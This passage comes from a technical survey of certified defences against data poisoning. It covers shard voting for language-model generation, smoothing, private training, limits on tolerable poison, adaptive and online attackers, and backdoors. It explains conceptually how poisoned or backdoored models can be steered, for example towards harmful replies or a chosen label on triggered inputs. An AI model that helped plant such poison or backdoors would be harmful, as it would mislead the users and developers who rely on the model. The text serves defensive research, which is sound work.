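A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Models can in principle vote on each token, but each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a certificate for the fifth token doesn't hold if the attacker can change the second. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token in turn and use the smallest certificate for the whole passage.

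Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two things a defender might want: stability, which means that no token changes, and validity, which means that the attacker cannot bring about a particular harmful output. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply about resetting an account. Eight choose "You", seven choose "To" and five choose "Please". A single poisoned shard can turn "You" into "To", so the reply has no stability certificate, but that change is harmless. Suppose the attacker instead wants the reply to begin with "Send", as in "Send your password", and no model votes for that word. Putting "Send" ahead of the other three words takes six poisoned shards, because five produce at best a four-way tie. Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, computes the number of poisoned shards needed for any vote and any target.

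Their largest test concerned software agents that choose which external tool to call. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on each. For the median request, an attacker would need at least 249 changes, or 0.5% of the dataset, to produce a different valid tool call. This is almost the maximum possible with 500 shards, so nearly all the models must have agreed. Additions and deletions count as separate changes, so an attacker who replaces examples might need only half as many replacements.

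The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. But a response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running the 500 models in parallel would reduce the time but require much more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, because the models share the earlier layers. However, accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 changes.

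Longer answers were harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker split a dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers into 20 shards, and trained three models of one to four billion parameters on it. With one poisoned example, ordinary voting guaranteed that an average of about six tokens would stay unchanged, and a two-stage vote with a run-off raised this to about eight. With nine poisoned examples, the most that can be certified with 20 shards, the guarantee covered only about one token even with the run-off. The validity guarantee, which rules out the harmful answer, lasted longer, at more than 20 tokens with one poisoned example and eight or nine tokens with nine.

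The models did much better against an actual attack, even though it was larger than any certificate covers. The attack altered 10% of the preference data to make the models mention a chosen person or company. Its highest success rate against a single model was 49%, which fell to below 6% when the same model was used in an ensemble.

These certificates apply only to the fine-tuning data. All the models start from the same pretrained weights, so poison in the pretraining data could affect every vote at once. Ghitu and Wicker also list triggered backdoors as an open problem.

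### Random subsets and added noise

A defender can also train each model on a random sample of the data, called bagging, instead of on a fixed shard. Suppose 60 of 60,000 examples are poisoned and each model trains on 100 examples. The chance that a model's sample contains any poison is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. Even if one poisoned example fully controls a model, no class can gain or lose more than 9.5 percentage points of the vote, so the poisoning cannot overturn a lead of more than 19 points.

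These figures refer to the vote of models trained on all possible samples. There are too many samples to train a model on each, so the defender estimates the vote from a limited number of models, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, at a confidence level of 99.9%.

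Randomized smoothing means averaging a model's predictions over random changes to its inputs. Bagging is one case, and adding noise to the training examples is another. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes, the clean and poisoned datasets look nearly the same with noise added, so models trained on them vote nearly the same way. Rosenfeld and co-authors used this idea in 2020 to defend against changed labels, by flipping each label at random with a fixed probability. For linear classifiers, they could calculate the average vote exactly, without training thousands of models.

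Weber and co-authors added noise to the features of every example in the dataset. Their certificate limits the total change across the dataset, which turned out to be very restrictive. Levine and Feizi report that on MNIST-1-7, the largest certified change was equivalent to two pixels in the entire training set.

### Four separate limits

Rose and Oprea combine sampling with noise, and describe the attacker by four separate limits:

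- the number of training examples it may alter;
- how far it may move the features of each altered example;
- how far it may change the label of each altered example;
- how far it may change the test input, for example by adding a trigger.

A defender can set any of these limits to zero or remove it. If changes to features and labels are unlimited and the test input is fixed, the certificate reduces to the one for bagging.

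Limiting how far the attacker can change an example's features helps because a slightly altered example is hard to tell from the original once noise is added. Suppose the attacker moves an example by a distance D and the defender adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to each feature. The total variation distance between the noisy clean example and the noisy altered one is 2Φ(D/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On MNIST, Rose and Oprea used σ = 0.5. At D = 1 the formula gives 0.68, so a model that has drawn one altered example changes its vote with probability at most 0.68, instead of 1 under plain bagging. At D = 2 it gives 0.95, which removes almost all the benefit. In their experiments, the certificates were much larger than those for bagging at D = 1 and almost the same at D = 2.

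More noise would cover larger changes, but it also makes the examples harder to learn from. Noise in the labels is even more damaging, because the model learns what to predict only from the labels. Adding label noise improved on plain bagging only when there were two classes.

A distance of 1 is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it lets the attacker turn one pixel from black to white, or change 100 pixels by a tenth each. This limit may fit someone who tampers with existing images and has to get past a human inspector, but it doesn't fit an ordinary contributor, who can upload a photograph of anything. A customer who reviews a product writes new text rather than slightly editing an honest review, and it's unclear what a small distance would be for text. Rose and Oprea's attacker also can't add or delete examples, although adding them is easiest for most outsiders.

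In the MNIST backdoor experiments, the trigger could also change the test input by a distance of at most 1. With 2% of the training set poisoned, the combined method kept a certified accuracy of more than 45% at telling ones from sevens. That is a clear improvement over noise without sampling, which certified nothing at that rate, but random guessing would score about 50% on this task.

### Private training

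Differential privacy is designed to keep a trained model from revealing whether any one person's data were in the training set. Training is differentially private with parameter η if adding or deleting one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^η. If each example has little effect on the trained model, it is also hard for an attacker to poison the model with only a few examples.

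Changing k training examples multiplies the probability of a mistake by at most e^(kη). Suppose η = 0.1, and private training on clean data has a 5% chance of producing a model that misclassifies a certain input. After 10 changes, that chance is at most 5% × e, or about 14%. After 23 changes, the bound is still just under 50%, so a majority vote over many training runs would still be correct. At 24 changes, the bound rises to about 55%, and the vote is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

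Rose and Oprea trace this approach to Ma and co-authors (2019), who used it to bound a model's overall accuracy. Liu and co-authors (2023) extended it to individual predictions, and Saxena and co-authors (2026) found a more efficient way to analyse training with many private steps. The guarantee needs no assumption about the distribution of the clean data. But because the factor grows exponentially with k, certifying against many changes requires a very small η. Private training reduces η by adding noise, which can make the model less accurate.

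### Bounding the parameters that training can reach

All these methods change how the model is trained. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, instead analyse ordinary training and work out how far an attacker could have pushed it. Their algorithm keeps a lower and an upper limit for each parameter:

1. Before training, set both limits to the parameter's starting value.
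2. For each batch of examples, bound every example's gradient over all parameter values within the current limits.
3. Assume that up to n examples in the batch are poisoned in the most harmful way, and bound the average gradient.
4. Move the limits by the largest and smallest steps that these gradients allow.

At the end of training, every model the attacker could have produced lies within the limits. If all the models in that range classify an input the same way, the prediction is certified. The method works against attackers who can change features and labels by bounded amounts, and against those who can add or remove arbitrary examples. In the second case the defender has to clip the gradients (cap their size), because otherwise a single example could move the parameters without limit.

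The number n applies to each batch, whereas the other certificates count changes to the whole dataset. The limits therefore also cover an attacker who chooses new poison for every batch during training, which makes them looser.

They are also loose because the algorithm combines parameter values and gradients that can't occur together. Suppose the model is a single number θ, each training step moves it a tenth of the way towards the average response in the batch, and the attacker can shift that average by up to 0.05 in either direction. However long training lasts, the attacker can't move θ by more than 0.05 from where it would have been, so the true range is at most 0.1 wide. But the algorithm combines the highest possible θ with the gradient at the lowest possible θ, so its range grows by 10% plus 0.01 at every step, reaching a width of 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50.

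This is why Sosnin and colleagues often need larger batches and fewer passes through the data than usual. Their bounds also weaken quickly as networks get deeper, and are poor for tasks with many classes. On MNIST with changed labels, their method beat Rosenfeld's smoothing only when few labels were changed, and it never beat Levine and Feizi's vote. But the vote required training 3,000 models, while their method typically took less than twice as long as training one model.

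Sosnin and colleagues got stronger guarantees when they kept most of the model fixed. They trained a classifier of retinal scans without the rarest disease, then fine-tuned its last layers on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed that disease. When the attacker could change only labels, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch were changed.

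### How large a budget any defence could allow

A poor certificate may mean that the defence is weak or that the task is easy to poison. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a limit that would apply to every defence. They conjecture that if even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a certain input correctly, then no defence with a training set of N examples can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned ones for that input. They assume that the attacker knows the clean distribution and can both add and delete examples. Roughly, at that rate any n examples drawn from the training set are likely to include a poisoned one, so the learner is unlikely to get the n clean examples it needs.

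The proof covers a few idealised tasks. In the simplest, the examples already form 100 perfectly separated groups, and the learner only has to find out which of 100 labels belongs to each group. It needs on the order of 100 examples to see one from the group it is asked about. An attacker can swap the labels of two groups by changing 2% of the data. The result looks exactly like clean data in which the two groups really do have each other's labels, so no learner that treats all labels alike can detect the swap. This is the same argument that showed why some assumption is always necessary, since one dataset could have come from either of two clean distributions.

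In another of their proofs, each class follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and the learner doesn't know the centres. Suppose there are 10 classes, and a test point is 0.1 closer to its own class's centre than to the next nearest. Two normal distributions whose centres are 0.1 apart have a total variation distance of 0.04. The learner needs on the order of 10/0.04 = 250 clean examples, and an attacker needs to poison on the order of 0.04/10 = 0.4% of the data. So inputs near a class boundary are harder to learn and easier to attack.

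If the conjecture is true, the largest share of poisoned examples a defence can tolerate is on the order of 1/n, where n is the number of examples needed to learn the task. For a task that takes 10,000 examples to learn, the limit would be around 0.01%, ignoring constants. Collecting more data increases the number of poisoned examples a defence can tolerate, but not their share. A limit on the share is less reassuring if the effort an attack takes doesn't grow with the dataset, and experiments on undefended language models suggest that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents can be enough.

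The conjecture also implies that voting over shards is close to the best possible defence. With the most data-efficient learner and shards of about n examples, each model is accurate enough for the right class to win by a clear margin. The vote then tolerates a constant fraction of N/n changes, which matches the conjectured limit up to a constant factor. Learners that need less data would therefore improve the defence. Wang and colleagues reduced the data needed by using better data augmentation, which creates varied copies of the training images. At similar accuracy, the certified number of changes roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs.

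Pretraining can reduce n much further, which probably explains why Ghitu and Wicker could use shards of only 100 examples. But the defender then has to trust the pretraining data, so some of the assumption about the attacker's budget now applies to that data instead.

### Exact tolerance is hard to compute

The certificates in this section are lower bounds, so an attacker may need many more changes than the certified number. A defender might prefer to know the exact number, but *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is hard to compute even for linear classifiers and an attacker who can change only labels. In that setting, it is the smallest number of labels the attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the altered data and gives a chosen test point the label the attacker wants. Deciding whether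 this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so there is no polynomial-time method unless P = NP.

The proof uses the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Gupta and colleagues turn each point and each link into a training example. They arrange the features so that the test example gets the wrong label only if, for every link, the attacker changes the label of that link or of a point at one of its ends. Changing a point is at least as useful as changing a link, so the smallest successful attack changes exactly as many labels as there are points in the smallest vertex cover. A fast method for finding the smallest attack would therefore also solve the vertex cover problem.

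They therefore compute a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they divide the data into small parts, solve each part exactly, and add up the results. The sum is a valid lower bound because a classifier that fits the whole altered dataset also fits each part of it, and no label belongs to two parts. For the upper bound, they search for a classifier that mislabels the test point and count the training labels that disagree with it.

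The upper bound can reveal very fragile predictions. Gupta and colleagues found that after two labels were changed in a dataset of thousands of handwritten digits, a linear classifier could fit all the training data and read a particular zero as a four. They assume nothing about how the defender trains, so a particular learner might still choose another classifier that fits the same data. But a defender who relies only on the data and the choice of a linear model cannot certify that prediction against even two wrong labels.

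## What the attacker knows and when it acts

The guarantee for a vote over shards holds even against an attacker who has read the whole training set. Other guarantees, such as those for Huber contamination, assume an attacker who hasn't seen the sample. A defender who relies on one of these needs to know how much of it still holds if the attacker sees the data first.

### One description for many attackers

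Blanc and Valiant answer this for many kinds of attacker at once. They describe an attacker by a cost function ρ(x, y), which gives the cost of changing example x into y and is infinite if the change is not allowed. An adaptive attacker sees the sample and can then make any changes whose average cost per example is at most 1. An oblivious attacker must choose a rule for changing examples before seeing the sample, and the rule's expected cost on a random clean example must be at most 1.

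If every change costs 1/ε, an adaptive attacker can alter at most a fraction ε of the sample, which is strong contamination. With the same costs, an oblivious attacker gives total-variation contamination. If changing features has infinite cost, the attacker can alter only labels. Other costs limit the attacker to only adding examples or only deleting them.

Now suppose an algorithm needs n examples and works against the oblivious attacker. To protect it from the adaptive one, the defender collects a larger sample of m examples, picks n of them at random after the attack, and runs the same algorithm on those. Blanc and Valiant prove that this changes the attacker's best chance of causing any particular kind of failure by at most δ, provided that m is at least of order

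n⁴ (ln q)² / δ⁴,

where q is the number of options the attacker has for each example. If it can only keep or delete an example, q is 2.

### Why a random subsample helps

Some adaptive attackers have effects that no oblivious attacker can reproduce. Suppose the clean data are tosses of a fair coin and the attacker may change half of them. An adaptive attacker can count the heads and tails and convert the rarer kind, so the sample becomes all heads or all tails with equal probability, and any two examples match. An oblivious attacker's examples are independent draws from one distribution, so they always match only if that distribution always gives heads or always gives tails, and then the sample is the same every time.

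However, an oblivious attacker could reproduce the adaptive attack exactly by tossing its own coin to choose between those two distributions. Choosing at random between plans does no better on average than using the best plan, so a guarantee against every oblivious plan also covers the adaptive attack.

Blanc and Valiant prove that such a mixture of oblivious plans always comes close to matching the adaptive attack. In their proof, they reveal a few random examples from the corrupted sample. Given those examples, a small random batch of the rest behaves almost like independent draws. In the coin example, revealing one toss is enough. Revealing more examples brings the rest closer to independence, but it may also leave a distribution that no oblivious attacker is allowed to choose. When m is large, they can reveal enough examples to get close to independence and still keep the distribution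 within the oblivious attacker's limits.

### What the protection costs

For n = 100, q = 2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 500 billion examples, ignoring constants. The theorem is therefore more useful for classifying attackers than for choosing a sample size. Blanc and Valiant suggest that practitioners try subsampling when they are unsure what attacker they face, but the theorem gives no guarantee at practical sample sizes.

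Some increase is unavoidable. Suppose a firm wants to estimate how many customers it has from 5,000 random transactions, and every customer is equally likely to appear. About 12 pairs of transactions will share a customer if the firm has a million customers, and about 125 pairs will if it has 100,000. An adaptive attacker who can delete 5% of the records can remove all the repeats in either case, so the firm can't tell which number is right. An oblivious attacker doesn't know which customers will repeat, so its deletions change the estimate only slightly. Blanc and Valiant prove that, for N possible customers, the task requires on the order of √N records against the oblivious attacker and N against the adaptive one, up to logarithmic factors.

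The formula also gives no finite sample size when the attacker has infinitely many options. Blanc and Valiant report that later researchers found a task of this kind that a learner can solve with a finite sample when an oblivious attacker adds data, but cannot solve with any finite sample when an adaptive attacker does.

Defenders who use the filter for means or Sever don't need this conversion, since those proofs already cover strong contamination.

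### A case where seeing the data helps a great deal

Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*. They studied LASSO, which sets most of a regression's weights to exactly zero. Analysts use it to select the features that matter, such as a few genes out of thousands.

Deng and colleagues model an attacker who adds k rows of limited size and succeeds if LASSO then selects a different set of features. A data-oblivious attacker knows the algorithm and the exact clean distribution but hasn't seen the clean rows, while a data-aware attacker has seen them all. They prove that for any k and any two success rates, such as 1% and 99%, there is a problem in which no oblivious attacker succeeds more than 1% of the time but an aware attacker succeeds at least 99%.

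The proof relies on the fact that, with enough irrelevant features, at least one will probably correlate with the response in the sample by chance, almost strongly enough for LASSO to select it. A few poisoned rows can then get it selected. The aware attacker finds this feature by looking through the data. The oblivious attacker can't tell which feature it is, and the limit on row size prevents it from strengthening the correlations of all the irrelevant features at once.

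Deng and colleagues tested this on random data with 300 rows and 500,000 features. They used the same attack method and varied only how much of the data the attacker could see when choosing a feature. The oblivious attacker needed many more poisoned rows on average than the fully informed one. On two medical datasets, each with fewer than 200 people and thousands of genes, even an attacker who saw half the rows could not identify the most vulnerable gene. Partial knowledge helped more on digit images, which are less noisy.

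### Why the two results are compatible

Deng and colleagues argue that keeping training data secret can improve security, but Blanc and Valiant conclude that secrecy adds little. They differ mainly in what they let the defender do. In the LASSO problem, the learner trains on every row the attacker has seen. In Blanc and Valiant's theorem, it collects far more rows and, after the attack, trains on a random few, which replaces the secrecy of the data. The attacker can still find the feature that correlates with the response by chance in the full sample, but a different feature will probably do so in the subsample, and the attacker doesn't know which rows the subsample contains.

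Deng and colleagues fix the number of rows the attacker can poison. In Blanc and Valiant's model the fraction is fixed instead, so the attacker can poison more rows as the sample grows.

The two papers also define harm differently. Deng and colleagues compare the selected features with those the same rows would have produced without poison. Blanc and Valiant apply a fixed test to the output, such as whether it names the truly relevant features. This difference matters less than the sample size, because in the LASSO theorem the clean data almost always yield the truly relevant features, so the two definitions nearly coincide.

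Keeping the dataset secret may be worthwhile for a defender that can't collect billions more examples, such as a hospital with 187 patients. Deng and colleagues compare this secrecy to the secret randomness in cryptography, since the attacker may know everything except which examples the defender drew. But their guarantee no longer holds if the attacker obtains the dataset, and data from public websites are hard to keep secret.

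### Random, malicious and nasty noise

The mildest kind of error commonly assumed in classification is random label noise, which flips every label with the same probability, below one half. Learners can often correct for it. Suppose 80% of messages containing one word are spam, and 30% of those containing another. With 10% of labels flipped, the observed rates are 74% and 34%. The first word still has the higher rate, and a learner given the flip rate can calculate the original rates. Blanc and colleagues note that many efficient algorithms can reach any accuracy despite this noise.

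Malicious and nasty noise are more harmful because an attacker can concentrate its changes. For learners that must handle every distribution of inputs, Blanc and colleagues extend guarantees from malicious to nasty noise by treating a nasty attack as deletions followed by additions. Deleting correctly labelled examples leaves data that look like clean data from another distribution, which the learner must already handle. The only new errors are on the deleted part, at most ε of the original distribution. A learner with error τ under malicious noise therefore has error of about τ(1 − ε) + ε under nasty noise. The subsampling theorem then extends the result from oblivious attackers to those who see the sample.

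Engineers often make a learner more reliable by training several models on separate pieces of the data and keeping the one that does best on a held-out piece. An attacker who sees the whole dataset can coordinate its changes across the pieces, so the held-out score may be misleading. Blanc and colleagues prove that this procedure can fail under nasty noise, and construct a more complicated one that works.

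When the distribution of inputs is fixed, the gap between the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large, but it is only about a factor of two for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples. An algorithm does this if adding the same input once with each label doesn't affect its output. Many algorithms that rely on correlations between features and labels have this property. A malicious attacker needs two corrupted examples to imitate a nasty attacker's replacement of one example. The first contradicts the original and cancels it, and the second supplies the replacement. So an efficient algorithm of this kind that tolerates 10% malicious noise can be turned into one that tolerates almost 5% nasty noise.

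### The lowest possible error

The error limits quoted earlier for malicious and nasty noise apply to deterministic rules, which always give the same answer for the same input. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that rules that answer partly at random can achieve lower error.

Suppose one newsletter makes up 10% of all mail, and the attacker can change 5% of the training labels. The attacker changes the labels on half the copies, so the training data has equal numbers marked "spam" and "legitimate" whichever is correct. A deterministic rule must give every copy the same label, and if that label is wrong, its error is 10%. A rule that labels each copy by a fair coin flip has an expected error of 5%, whichever label is correct.

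The table gives the lowest error a learner can guarantee, ignoring a small excess that shrinks as the sample grows. The percentages are for ε = 0.05.

| What the attacker can do | Deterministic rule | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | ε/(1 − ε), 5.3% | half of ε/(1 − ε), 2.6% |
| Nasty noise, input distribution unknown | 2ε, 10% | 1.5ε, 7.5% |
| Nasty noise, input distribution known | 2ε, 10% | ε, 5% |
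| Changing labels only | 2ε, 10% | ε, 5% |

Knowing the distribution of inputs therefore lowers the best guaranteed error rate under nasty noise from 7.5% to 5%. This probably helps because the learner can detect when the attacker has deleted most examples of some kind, whereas otherwise it might treat them as naturally rare. A large enough set of clean, unlabelled examples can take the place of a full description of the distribution, so a company could benefit from a trustworthy archive of unlabelled messages.

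Blanc shows that random answers are needed only when a single input is very common, like the newsletter. If no input makes up much of the data, the learner can choose the answer to each input at random in advance and get a deterministic rule with about the same error.

Most of these learners repeatedly find the rule with the fewest mistakes on a weighted dataset, which is itself computationally hard for linear classifiers. For the 5% guarantee with a known distribution, it is an open problem whether even a fast method for that step would lead to an efficient learner.

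The noise model also matters more with randomised learners. Among deterministic learners, minimising training mistakes is optimal for all the noise models in the table, but Blanc proves that no single randomised learner can achieve the best error for both malicious noise and label changes. A defender who wants the lowest error must therefore know which attacker to expect. The learner designed for malicious noise is a reasonable compromise, since it guarantees 1.5ε in the other cases.

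### Attackers who react during training

The attacks discussed so far corrupt the dataset once, before training. But a company may update its model continually from users' ratings, and an attacker can then watch how the model changes before submitting its next rating. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) compute certificates against such attackers in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. The learner receives one example at a time and updates its parameters after each. With probability ε, the example comes from the attacker, who knows the full history of the parameters and can choose any example in a bounded set. The certificate is an upper bound on the long-run average loss.

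To compute it, the defender looks for a function λ of the parameters θ and a number c such that, for every θ and every example the attacker could submit,

(loss at θ) + (expected λ after the next update) − (λ at θ) ≤ c.

Summing this inequality over many updates cancels every λ term except the first and last. Dividing by the number of updates makes those two negligible, so the average loss is at most c whatever the attacker's strategy.

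Suppose a website keeps a running estimate of an average rating and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new rating. Honest ratings have mean 0 and variance 1, the attacker supplies 5% of ratings, and the site accepts values from −10 to 10. Without poison, the average squared error is about 0.05. An attacker who always submits 10 raises it to 0.55. An attacker who watches the estimate can do more damage by pushing it further from 0 on whichever side it is already on. With λ(θ) = 7.3θ², the inequality holds for c = 0.72, so no attacker can push the average squared error above 0.72.

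Bose and colleagues also use quadratic functions for λ, because a computer can then search efficiently for the lowest c. For linear classifiers, they have to relax the problem to make it convex, which can make the certificate looser. They use the certificates to choose the learning rate and the amount of regularisation. They make this choice on related datasets, since a company doesn't know its future data. For example, they used other pairs of digits to choose the settings for telling ones from sevens.

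Bose and colleagues tested pairs of classes from three image datasets, with poisoning rates of 1% to 5%. None of the three kinds of attack they tried exceeded the certificate. They also trained a model to predict how people rate a chatbot's answers for helpfulness and correctness, since developers use such reward models to train language models. Badly chosen settings made this model much easier to poison. It was a linear model on top of fixed features from BERT, an existing language model. They leave deep networks to future work, so the certificates don't yet cover the chatbots that motivated the work.

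### Choosing when to strike

In this model the attacker controls what its examples contain but not when they arrive. If it could also control the timing, it could submit ten ratings of 10 in a row in the ratings example. These would move the estimate from 0 to about 6.5, even if they were the only forged ratings among 10,000.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, analyse an attacker that knows the entire stream of examples, can insert poison anywhere, and cares only about the final model. They prove that a filter that limits only the size of each example is a weak defence for logistic regression. A simple attack brings the model close to any target, and halving the remaining distance takes only a fixed number of extra examples.

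Wang and colleagues also considered a weaker attacker who knows only past examples, can insert poison only at set positions, and wants to raise the loss over the whole stream. Filters worked well against this attacker when the classes were easy to separate, but the attacker could still do serious damage on harder problems. The slab filter looked the most promising, but they computed its class centres from clean data that the attacker couldn't alter.

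### Limits on how early and how long

A defender can also assume a limit on when the attacker acts instead of on how many examples it poisons. Someone who controls many fake accounts may be able to submit a million examples as easily as a thousand, but can't submit them retroactively. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes two such limits. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration is the time between its first and last poisoned examples. Within those limits, the attacker may add or remove any number of examples.

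The defence resembles the vote over shards, but groups the examples by date. Each month, the defender trains one new model on recent data, and the latest k models vote on each prediction. If each model uses one month of data and an attack began at most eight months ago, the attack can affect only the newest eight models.

Suppose 24 monthly models classify a headline. The newest twenty vote for "politics". Of the oldest four, three vote for "world news" and one for "travel". An attacker who forged every headline from the last eight months could switch the newest eight models to "world news", but "politics" would still win by 12 votes to 11. If the attack began nine months ago, "world news" could win by 12 votes to 11.

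If each model uses three months of data instead, an attack lasting one month can affect three models. Longer training windows therefore weaken the guarantee against attacks of limited duration.

Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published over 71 months, in 41 categories. A single model trained on the latest month was 54.09% accurate, and a vote of 24 monthly models was only slightly less accurate. For a sizable share of the test headlines, the vote's predictions were provably safe against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

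The defence assumes that the clean distribution changes slowly enough for old data to stay useful. When Wang and Feizi trained on the latest 12 months instead of only the latest month, accuracy on world news fell from 59.00% to 25.56%, probably because the news had changed. On travel, it rose from 52.30% to 62.26%. A defender whose data change quickly has fewer useful months to include in the vote.

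An attacker can get around the time limits by posting a little poison every month. The same vote still gives some protection when the training window is a single month, because each example then influences only one model. With 20 votes against 3, the prediction is safe from any eight additions or deletions, however far apart in time.

Bose and colleagues class this as a defence against static attacks, because the theorem compares two fixed datasets. But the theorem allows any content in the affected months, so it also covers an attacker who watches each month's model and adapts, as long as honest contributors don't change what they submit in response to the model.

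The guarantee depends heavily on the dates. Wang and Feizi assume that an attacker can choose when to post, and can block someone's upload and resubmit it later, but cannot set dates directly. A company that records when its own users submit data can probably rely on this. Dates on other people's websites are less secure, because whoever runs a site could backdate a page, or rewrite an old page without changing its date. With false dates, an attacker could place poison in all 24 months at once. A defender can instead use the date it first collected each example, but only if it has been collecting for long enough. If it downloads everything today, every example has the same date, so the data cannot be split by date for the vote.

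## Attacks on chosen inputs: targeted poisoning and backdoors

Learning theorists' guarantees under malicious or nasty noise bound the average error over the clean distribution. A backdoor can leave that average almost unchanged, because clean data rarely contain the trigger.

Suppose a phrase occurs in one clean message per million, and poisoning makes a spam filter let through any message that contains it. The filter's average error rises by at most one in a million. In general, if a clean input contains the trigger with probability p, an attacker can plant a backdoor without raising the model's average error by more than p. Even a theorem that limits the error to 0.1% above the best possible therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor. Testing on clean data would probably miss it too, because a test set of 10,000 messages has only a 1% chance of containing the phrase.

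Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested eight backdoor attacks on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using 150 poisoned images by default. Their network was 92.0% accurate without poison. Across the attacks, accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed between 91.5% and 92.1%, but the network gave the attacker's chosen label to between 76.5% and 99.9% of photographs with the trigger.

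### A small error that can be placed anywhere

A targeted attack can succeed without a rare trigger. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) studies an attacker who sees both the training set and the test input, and replaces up to b of the m training examples to make the learner misclassify that input. The paper measures harm as the share of test inputs on which such an attack would succeed. The attacker can prepare a different poisoned dataset for each input, so each resulting model may have a low average error even if every attack succeeds.

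In their main example, the clean inputs lie on two circles, one directly above the other, with positive points on the upper circle and negative points on the lower one. The learner separates them with a plane through the point midway between the circles. To target a point on the upper circle, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the diametrically opposite arc of the lower circle. A slightly tilted plane now fits all the labels. If that plane were the true rule, clean data would look exactly like this poisoned data, so a learner that handles clean data well has to learn the tilted plane and so mislabels the target.

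With a budget of 1%, the attacker in this proof flips about 0.67% of the labels. The learner's average error is also about 0.67%, but the attacker can place those errors around any input it chooses. Gao and colleagues prove that, however small the fixed share of poison, a learner that succeeds on clean data will misclassify almost every targeted input in this example once the sample is large enough. More data helps the attacker here because it makes the learner more likely to learn the tilt. For average error, they cite a 2002 algorithm by Bshouty and co-authors whose error is of order b/m. So if one example in 1,000 is poisoned, the average error can stay small while nearly every targeted attack succeeds.

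### Budgets that grow more slowly than the data

The result changes if the attacker's share of the data shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Gao and colleagues prove that, in this case, any class of rules learnable from clean data remains learnable under targeted attacks. They assume that some rule in the class labels every clean example correctly.

One method is to train on a random subsample of √(m/b) examples. If the attacker controls 100 of 1,000,000 examples, the subsample has 100 examples, and the chance that it includes any poison is at most 1%. The method works only if the attacker can't predict which examples the learner will draw, and it doesn't produce certificates.

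Their other method, like Levine and Feizi's, takes a vote over shards, using about √(bm) of them. In the same example, that means 10,000 shards of 100 examples each. Suppose a model trained on 100 clean examples has a 99% chance of an error rate below 1%. If the attacker can't reorder the data, the proof then implies that at least 88% of test inputs almost certainly get a correct prediction that no attack within the budget can change. A more general version, with larger constants, allows reordering. Levine and Feizi's certificates depend on the actual lead in each vote, whereas this theorem shows in advance that most leads will be large enough.

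A budget that grows more slowly than the data is plausible for an attacker with a fixed number of accounts. It is less plausible if attackers make up a steady 1% of a site's users, because their contributions then grow with everyone else's.

In experiments on real datasets, Gao and colleagues found that more accurate methods, such as convolutional neural networks, tended to be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. They suggest that complex models fit their training data more closely, which makes it easier to cause an error on one particular input. Two common ways to reduce overfitting, dropout and penalising large weights, didn't reduce the vulnerability.

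### Turning a rare failure into a certain one

Even without an attacker, a learner will misclassify some inputs if it happens to draw an unlucky training sample. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, prove that an attacker can make such a failure nearly certain by replacing a small part of the sample. Suppose a deterministic learner misclassifies a chosen input on a fraction q of clean samples. An attacker who sees the sample can raise that probability to at least 1 − γ by replacing at most

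√(m × ln(1/(qγ)))

of the m examples. For a million examples and q = γ = 1%, that is about 3,035 replacements, or 0.3% of the data. Every replacement is a correctly labelled example that could have come from the clean distribution, so a defender who looks for wrong labels or impossible examples won't find any.

For example, suppose half of all messages come from phones and half from computers, and a filter misclassifies a certain invoice only when its million training messages include at least 501,163 from phones. The number from phones averages 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500, so chance alone produces such a sample about 1% of the time. In a typical sample, an attacker must replace about 1,163 computer messages with phone messages to cause the error. Replacing 2,326 is enough in 99% of samples.

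The general proof relies on concentration of measure. A distribution is concentrated if almost all its points lie close to any set that has a noticeable probability. Mahloujifar and colleagues treat the whole training set as a single point, and measure the distance between two training sets by the number of examples in which they differ. When the examples are independent, almost any training set of m examples can be turned into an unlucky one by replacing on the order of √m of them. This is true for any distribution of clean examples, so light tails or bounded variance wouldn't prevent the attack.

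The same argument applies to any bad outcome that clean data sometimes cause, such as an overall error above some threshold. But the attacker has to know the entire sample, and the proof shows only that the replacements exist, not how to find them efficiently. In earlier work, Mahloujifar and colleagues studied an attacker who had to choose each replacement before seeing later examples. Their attack raised the error only in proportion to the share of examples changed.

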